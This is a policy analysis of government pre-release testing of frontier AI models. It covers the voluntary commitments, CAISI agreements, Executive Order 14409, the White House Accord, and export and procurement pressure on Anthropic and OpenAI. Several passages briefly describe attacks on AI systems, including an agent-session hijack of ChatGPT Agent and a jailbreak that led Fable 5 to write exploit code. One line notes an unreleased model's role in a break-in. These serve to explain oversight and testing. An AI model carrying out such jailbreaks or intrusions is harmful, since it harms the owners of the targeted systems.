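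The high scores do not show that the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues did not measure what companies were doing before July 2023. The early signatories may have signed because they already worked in roughly the way the White House wanted. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but this also helps them advertise the models. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as compliance and require companies to report on it, perhaps after six months.

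Public embarrassment can sometimes make up for the lack of a formal penalty. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) describes an open letter in which 60 British politicians accused Google of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. They said this broke a different set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed at an international summit in 2024. The letter came from the campaign group PauseAI, and the signatories had no power to make Google act.

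### Signs of a routine

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two institutes more testing work in 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside testers had received early access to its o3 model, and it named the American and British institutes and three private evaluators among its testing partners. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic had both institutes test successive versions of its "Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Repeated testing lets a developer fix a filter and check whether the fix worked, which a single test just before release does not.

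A company might want such tests because they can uncover security flaws in its products. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for a user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could impersonate the user and remotely control the agent's session. CAISI's demonstration attack combined ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and it succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The government also learned how attackers might use AI agents.

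This is the closest match in the record to Nincic's catalytic model. The two companies gave deeper access in 2025 than in 2024, although neither government had announced a larger reward. The arrangements also continued after Sunak lost office in July 2024 and the Trump administration took over the American institute in January 2025. However, much of the new work concerned safeguards that the companies needed to get right anyway, so it is weaker evidence of how they would treat a test that was inconvenient or helped only the government.

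It is less clear how widely other developers had adopted this practice. In January 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked in the British parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI early access to their newest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. He declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic broke with this practice and declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

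### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Google and Microsoft had made their commitments to the White House nearly three years earlier, and xAI had taken part in the Bletchley session on testing two and a half years earlier. NIST called the collaborations "expanded", so there may have been earlier work with these companies. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not specify in its announcement which terms had changed.

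By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had still not released. Even if the count goes back to the memoranda of August 2024, that is about two a month, which is fast for such a small centre. The agreements also provide for assessments after release, and NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release, how long they lasted or how many companies' models they covered.

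Testers had reportedly gained deeper access as well. Developers now frequently supplied models with reduced safeguards, and the new agreements supported testing in classified environments. In 2023, British testers had agreed to keep secrets out of their prompts because the models ran on the companies' computers. In a classified facility, American testers could ask directly about nuclear weapons or an unpublished software weakness. NIST reported that the agreements allowed such testing, but did not say how often it had happened.

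Specialists from across the government can join the tests and give feedback through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). When the American institute set it up in November 2024, its members came from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to the US Department of Commerce. The taskforce gives a small centre access to expertise in areas such as nuclear weapons that it could not build up itself. This makes the feedback more valuable to companies, but more agencies learn about their models' weaknesses.

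The government still offered the companies no money, but it gave them feedback they could use to improve their products. It also gave them a single office to deal with, because the commerce secretary had made CAISI the industry's main contact for testing commercial AI. A company worried about separate requests from half a dozen agencies might value that highly. The agreements remained voluntary, and the review of new models that President Trump's executive order introduced a month later was voluntary too.

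OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with the centre for almost two years, so their renegotiated agreements mostly continued an existing practice. Google DeepMind already had experience of British tests. The agreements were a bigger step for xAI, but signing one does not itself change a company's routine, and evidence of a change would have to come from its later releases.

### Whether companies joined to forestall regulation

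A rival explanation for all these agreements is that companies accepted voluntary tests to avoid compulsory ones, and the timing fits this at every stage. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, warned in 2023 that governments should have been legislating but were letting large technology companies take the lead (von Thun, in *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth*).

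| Agreement | Regulation under discussion at the time |
|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The White House was preparing an executive order and planned to seek legislation |
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | The European Union was completing its AI Act, and President Biden had signed an executive order three days earlier |
| American memoranda, August 2024 | California's legislature was about to vote on a broad AI bill |
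| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | The Trump administration was considering a requirement to clear new models before release |

The White House announced the commitments alongside a planned executive order and legislation, and the companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. In Britain, Sunak said shortly before the Bletchley summit that countries "shouldn't be in a rush to regulate" (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). A company could reasonably have concluded that cooperating would help delay regulation, although there is no evidence that Sunak offered to hold off on regulation in exchange for access.

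Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (August 2024) also mentioned the coming vote in California. Sam Altman welcomed OpenAI's agreement and said it was important that testing happened "at the national level", according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. He may have been arguing against state regulation, or commenting on who is best placed to do the tests, since California has no equivalent of the NSA. He also said that the United States needed to keep leading, which is consistent with either reading.

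Timing alone is weak evidence of what prompted an agreement. Some government was considering AI regulation throughout these years, so an agreement signed in almost any month would have fallen close to a bill, a summit or an executive order. The most striking coincidence involves the May agreements, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes came a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance. Three companies could hardly have negotiated agreements in a day, so those reports cannot have prompted them, though the companies may have heard about the idea earlier.

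If companies hoped to prevent regulation, they had little immediate success. Biden signed the executive order about three months after the first White House commitments, and the European Union went ahead with its law. President Trump later rescinded Biden's order, which removed one reason to appear cooperative, yet OpenAI and Anthropic gave testers deeper access that same year. This suggests that fear of federal rules was not their only motive, though regulation may still have played a part, because European law still applied to them and American states were still writing bills.

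According to the documented record, the agreements came about because the British prime minister asked three chief executives for access and they agreed. A newly created American institute then negotiated written terms with two of those companies, and both have since described how the findings helped them repair their products. British officials similarly said in late 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because UK AISI was "world leading". But the same officials told MLex that they wanted to work with more companies, and that the legislation the government had promised would make this easier.

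## The 30-day review window in the US order of June 2026

The agreements of May 2026 left pre-release testing with a small centre in the Commerce Department. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second voluntary route under the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities.

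### From Mythos to a signed order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports Anthropic's warning that rivals could have comparable models within a year, perhaps without safeguards. The order's trusted partners are much like the organisations in Project Glasswing, though the order does not name Mythos.

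Tom's Hardware cites reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring on a planned order, and that an early draft would have made the review mandatory. A later draft, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May, gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while companies had pushed for 14. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. According to Geo News (2026), his former AI adviser David Sacks had phoned to warn that the measure would hurt the United States in its race with China. White House staff had thought Sacks supported it.

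The order that Trump signed twelve days later allows up to 30 days, which is much closer to the companies' figure than to the government's. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions and found only one other notable change, a requirement that the agencies consult the commerce secretary as well as the director of NIST, who works under the secretary. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war". In public, Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic each called it an important step.

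### How section 3 works

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, directed the agencies to design the voluntary framework and to use a classified test of cyber capability to set the threshold for covered frontier models. The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the CISA director. The wording is somewhat unclear about whether the NSA director determines the threshold, the status of each model or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both.

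A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many reports, including SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period*, wrongly describe this as 30 days before public release. Infosecurity Magazine gives the wording correctly.

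Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners, such as banks and utilities, on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so the government could have the model from 1 September, before any other outsider. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, the government would get it on 2 October, a day after the trusted partners. The public may wait much longer than 30 days after the government first gets the model, because the order doesn't limit how long trusted partners can have it before public release.

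Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still be within the order's terms. The order also includes no procedure for the end of the window. It does not require the government to issue a verdict or the developer to wait for one.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that someone allowed to use the model will misuse or steal it). These requirements respond to the companies' fear of leaks. But under its final section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States in court. A company that wanted compensation for a leak would have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

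The developer and the government then "collaborate" to choose the trusted partners, aiming to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order has no criteria for choosing them and no rule for settling disagreements. Before June, Anthropic had chosen its own partners for Mythos, so developers gave up some control over the choice.

The section ends by barring mandatory licensing, which gave the companies less than it might seem to. Just Security argues that the president could lawfully have required licensing only under an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

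### Whether the order is an exchange

The review window gives the government time to find out which systems a model can attack and to start repairing them. The government also gains a defensive tool, because another section of the order directs agencies to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

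The order is vaguer about what developers get. Agencies will share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the agencies decide how much to share. Those assessments could still be valuable. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists things that only the government has, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects participants to work more closely with security agencies, but also to face more probing questions about how they built and tested their models. It adds that collecting sensitive details of several companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers.

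Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and AI technology. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could include technical support and shared information. Anthropic had asked for help of this kind, and offering it in return for testing access would have been a good incentive. However, neither the order nor the memorandum makes the help conditional on access, so a company could in principle accept the help and decline the review.

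The order does not fit Nincic's exchange model well, because it does not offer a specific benefit for a specific concession. It could also cost the developer a lot. At the earlier example's invented figure of $20 million per day, a 14-day delay would cost $280 million, a 30-day delay $600 million and a 90-day delay $1.8 billion. Few companies would value a classified briefing at $600 million. The cost would be much lower if the review ran alongside other preparations for the release.

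The companies may have welcomed the order anyway because they had expected something stricter. Expectations are central to Baldwin's definition of a reward, and a company that had heard about a mandatory review, and then about a 90-day one, could see a voluntary 30-day review as a gain even if it would have preferred none.

Companies may also have feared the consequences of refusing. Executives have said that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, *Wall Street Journal*). This fear became more reasonable ten days after the signing, when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models. A developer that takes part mainly to avoid trouble is responding to pressure, even if it also finds the feedback useful.

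### The unpublished framework

The government spent the summer negotiating the details with the companies that would take part. A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The administration had still not published it by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed who had seen the framework among the things that outsiders did not know.

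The public knows the framework's contents only through people who spoke to reporters. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) is one of the fullest accounts. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. Nolan's source said it does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Ramkumar's sources expected it to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but perhaps not to Meta or to SpaceX, which owns xAI. A group of officials from across the administration will run the reviews, so companies may not have the single point of contact that the May agreements gave them.

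Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible instead of early versions. Testing later versions avoids some of the trouble that testers had with the unfinished version of OpenAI's o1. But when a model is ready to launch, each day of review is more likely to delay sales, and the developer has less time to fix what the reviewers find.

Late review also does little to reduce the risks from models that companies already use internally. An unreleased OpenAI model, for example, was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. Under one reported term, which may help slightly, models are to stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the company could not make full use of its new model during the review, but it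 could have used the model freely for months before that.

The clearest public example of a review under the framework is OpenAI's Astra. In early September, Sam Altman told Axios that the company had submitted the model and that the process was "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He did not say what the government had found. Neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place, so outsiders cannot tell how many developers have taken part.

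Reports differ on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Ramkumar reported that American ones were exempt, and The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported the same of Chinese ones. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) described an exemption for all open-weight models. These accounts are compatible, but CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) said the exclusion would last "at least for now", and Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could choose to submit a model. All of these reports rely on unnamed people. The order does not settle the matter, because it defines covered models by their cyber capability and does not distinguish between open and closed ones.

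An exemption for open models would leave out the models that are hardest to control after release, since a developer cannot take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It may make little difference for Chinese models, because Chinese companies would have to choose to submit them to a voluntary American review. It matters more for American developers such as Nvidia, which might have agreed to a review. Some developers of open models also worry that an exemption would lose them business, because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

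### Objections and proposed changes

The secrecy has drawn criticism. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that the public cannot judge how good the benchmarks are or see who helped shape the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation described the framework as a rulebook for protecting the public and said such a rulebook "doesn't work" if only the companies can read it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

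De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. De Mooy takes export control as a precedent, because the government has long published thresholds there, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Officials could similarly publish the kinds of cyber capability that trigger a review, so that developers could predict whether a model would qualify before they finished training it. They could also publish a threshold for the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure in advance. De Mooy would use this threshold only as a first screen, because later training can make a model much more capable with little extra computing power.

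The administration's main reply is that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. He wants a flexible structure that encourages companies and the government to share information. This is a reasonable argument against writing technical thresholds into law, but officials could still publish the current version of a voluntary framework and revise it a month later. A better argument for secrecy is that a detailed description of the tests might help developers train for them or show attackers what to look for. That would justify withholding the test questions, but not the rules on deadlines and partners.

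The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, since nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as assessors, with government agencies still making the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30 days.

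Practitioners disagree about whether 30 days is enough. Klaas Meinke of the security company Hadrian told SC Media that it is, because the dangers are familiar and the tests are fairly simple once a framework exists. Thirty days is also about the minimum that the European code of practice suggests for most evaluations, and far longer than UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Diana Kelley of Noma Security considers a pre-release review useful, but only as one checkpoint, because new risks appear when customers connect a model to their own data and software.

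De Mooy is more concerned about what happens when the review ends, and proposes a fixed period after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Officials would have to choose from a short list of outcomes and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. These rules would protect companies from open-ended delay, but they would also make the review look more like a licensing system, which the order rules out.

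Being chosen as a trusted partner could be worth a lot of money, because partners get to use a powerful model before their competitors do. De Mooy counts roughly 100 approved organisations and finds no published criteria for joining them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A rural water company, for example, could then show why it qualified without a contact in Washington.

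If a major developer declines to take part, nobody reviews its models under the order. The Congressional Research Service identifies this as a gap and adds that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow or the review too short. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the order but wants the government to have the power to block a release that poses an unacceptable risk to national security.

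Other critics think the arrangement is already compulsory in practice. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes a similar argument from the right. Both rely heavily on the government's interventions over particular models in June. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve or reject releases and that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models. This describes the order correctly, but the critics are concerned with what might happen to a company that refused.

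### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company hires its own outside auditor, whereas the June order relies on government testers.

The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator will separately assess the same controls. The internal team and the auditor will report to an independent committee of the board.

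| | Executive Order 14409 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside examiner | Government officials | An auditor or evaluator that the company engages |
| Subject of the examination | The model | The company's controls on its models |
| Risks | Advanced cyber capability | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models breaking into systems in unintended ways |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | During training and deployment |
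| Who receives the findings | Government agencies, and developers "as appropriate" | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for not taking part | None | None |

The Accord covers more kinds of risk than the order, and it applies while a company is still training a model or using it internally. It also includes Meta and xAI, which may fall outside the August framework. But it gives the government no access to models. An auditor could report that a company's monitoring works well without measuring how much damage the model could do, and the auditor would usually lack the secret knowledge of threats that government testers have.

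Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that the companies understood they had to "self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the Accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no technical standards for auditors to apply. The article still describes as valuable the principle, familiar from banking and other industries, that managers should not be the only people who judge their own controls. Unlike the Accord, however, banking has published standards for auditors and a regulator that can punish banks.

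Mark Zuckerberg defended the Accord as "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the companies' technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more cautious and said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts the government scrutiny that Trump ordered in June with the self-policing he endorsed in September. The Accord did not repeal the order, so a developer can submit a model to the government and also hire an auditor. The risk is that a company may now cite its auditor as a reason not to submit its model for government testing.

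The companies and the administration agreed on a timetable at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aims to have its board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies settle the standards that the auditors are supposed to check.

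## Pressure from export controls and government purchasing

Executive Order 14409 lets a developer decline a review without penalty. But the U.S. government also controls exports, buys software and decides which suppliers its contractors may use, and in 2026 it used all three powers against Anthropic. A company that receives a voluntary request has to consider how officials might use those powers if it refuses.

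In the earlier invented example, a three-day test left the developer $50 million worse off, and each day without its new model cost it $20 million. At that rate, an 18-day suspension, as long as the one the government imposed on Anthropic in June, would cost $360 million. The developer would accept the test unpaid if it thought refusing would raise the chance of such a suspension by about 14 percentage points. No official would have to make a threat, but this incentive works only if accepting tests makes a suspension less likely.

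### The government's powers

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter saying that one of its products now needs a licence. The controls apply inside the United States too, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

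Buying from a competitor puts much less pressure on a company than designating it a supply-chain risk, which is a formal finding that its products could endanger national security. The designation can stop government contractors, as well as the government, from using those products, so the company can lose private customers who want to keep their government work.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

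Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

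Lutnick cited a rule covering exports that might help foreign military intelligence and a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. He did not describe the evidence. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable, and later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its partners. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

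Anthropic objected that the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that all eight other models it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic also argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

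Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual support to the government's concern about foreign intelligence agencies. But the rule that Lutnick cited concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, and the law firm found no precedent for using it to restrict every foreigner in the world.

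It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and a bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument unpersuasive, because the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer sued over the order. The department withdrew the order a week later, which may have removed the need for a ruling.

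Even a legally doubtful order can be effective if the company must obey it while it waits for a court to rule. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether officials had first invited the company to fix the problem voluntarily and had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

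The government had access to Fable before its launch. American officials, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total working with Anthropic's own teams to attack the model's safeguards. None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Despite this cooperation, Anthropic still faced a suspension three days after release.

### What Anthropic agreed to

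On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments recorded in Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

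Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to the company. However, the new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. It said it would assign technical staff to work with the testers and give the testers a "significant" amount of computing power. Some of these commitments continued work begun nearly two years earlier, and Anthropic did not say which were new. The public record therefore does not show how much of this access the government demanded, or how much Anthropic would have offered anyway.

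Officials also described the process in conflicting ways. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. A week later, the White House denied that companies needed approval.

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol

That denial concerned OpenAI, which announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. Before the launch, OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company initially released the models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had told officials who was taking part. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives the number as around 20 organisations. The government approved them one by one, according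 to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. It had agreed because it thought doing so was the "strongest path" to a wider release within weeks.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI released the models widely two days later. A White House official replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

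Both accounts could be accurate. The government had no formal power to approve the release, but it had just taken a competitor's model off the market, so refusing would have been risky. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company may also have hoped to influence the review framework that agencies were then designing. But OpenAI described the process as one it hoped to avoid in future, so it probably wasn't motivated only by a wish to help.

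In both cases the government had seen the model before launch. Its pressure delayed or interrupted the release and gave testers more time, but did not obtain access from a company that had refused it. The episodes are therefore better evidence that pressure can control releases than that it can make an unwilling company grant access.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The longest dispute between Anthropic and the government was about military use, not testing. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk. They also told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it,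 even work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic brought two cases because the government had relied on two different laws. In its August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found the administration's record of its reasons "slim". The court ruled that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the court found a violation of Anthropic's right to speak publicly about how governments use AI.

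In the second case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law did not require a malicious motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use this ability to stop the model from doing authorised military work. They also attributed the designation to the failed contract negotiations, not to Anthropic's public statements.

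The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and prevent contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian summary of reports by Reuters and Al Jazeera. No court has confirmed that estimate. Since Anthropic earns little from government contracts, much of any loss probably came from other customers.

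On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the petition was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

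Supporters of the designation have a reasonable concern about military suppliers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). An army needs to know that the software it plans an operation around will work. That concern might justify choosing another supplier, but it hardly explains banning contractors from unrelated business with the company.

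Any effect on testing has to be inferred. Other developers may have learned that refusing one part of the government can be very expensive, and become more willing to accept a request from another. They may also have become more cautious about safeguards. Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A developer that fears a designation might tell government testers less about how its model decides to refuse requests.

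About three months after the designation, Anthropic was still working with American officials on tests of Fable's safeguards. Its court case with one department apparently did not prevent it from working with others.

### Does pressure help or harm voluntary testing?

On one view, voluntary testing works because companies know that the government has other powers. In its analysis of the June order, the law firm Ropes & Gray predicted that companies that didn't take part might face informal pressure, particularly once their peers had joined. Such pressure may help. The American nuclear industry's own inspectors, for example, were effective partly because a regulator could shut a plant down. Pressure could also discourage rivals from skipping tests to win customers, since they would risk government action.

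The government also spends little when pressure succeeds, as Baldwin's work on threats would predict. Anthropic promised staff, computing power and early access, and the government paid it nothing for them.

But the nuclear regulator had published rules, and a plant that followed them could expect to stay open. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter contained no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm considers the voluntary framework coercive in practice. Anthropic argued that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

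Unpredictable punishment weakens the incentive to cooperate. If testing has no effect on the risk of a suspension, the threat of one gives a developer no reason to accept a test. A developer that fears a test might uncover a flaw leading to a suspension has reason to refuse, or to show testers as little as possible. The Amazon report could also make developers wary of private researchers, who might take their findings to officials before the company has a chance to respond.

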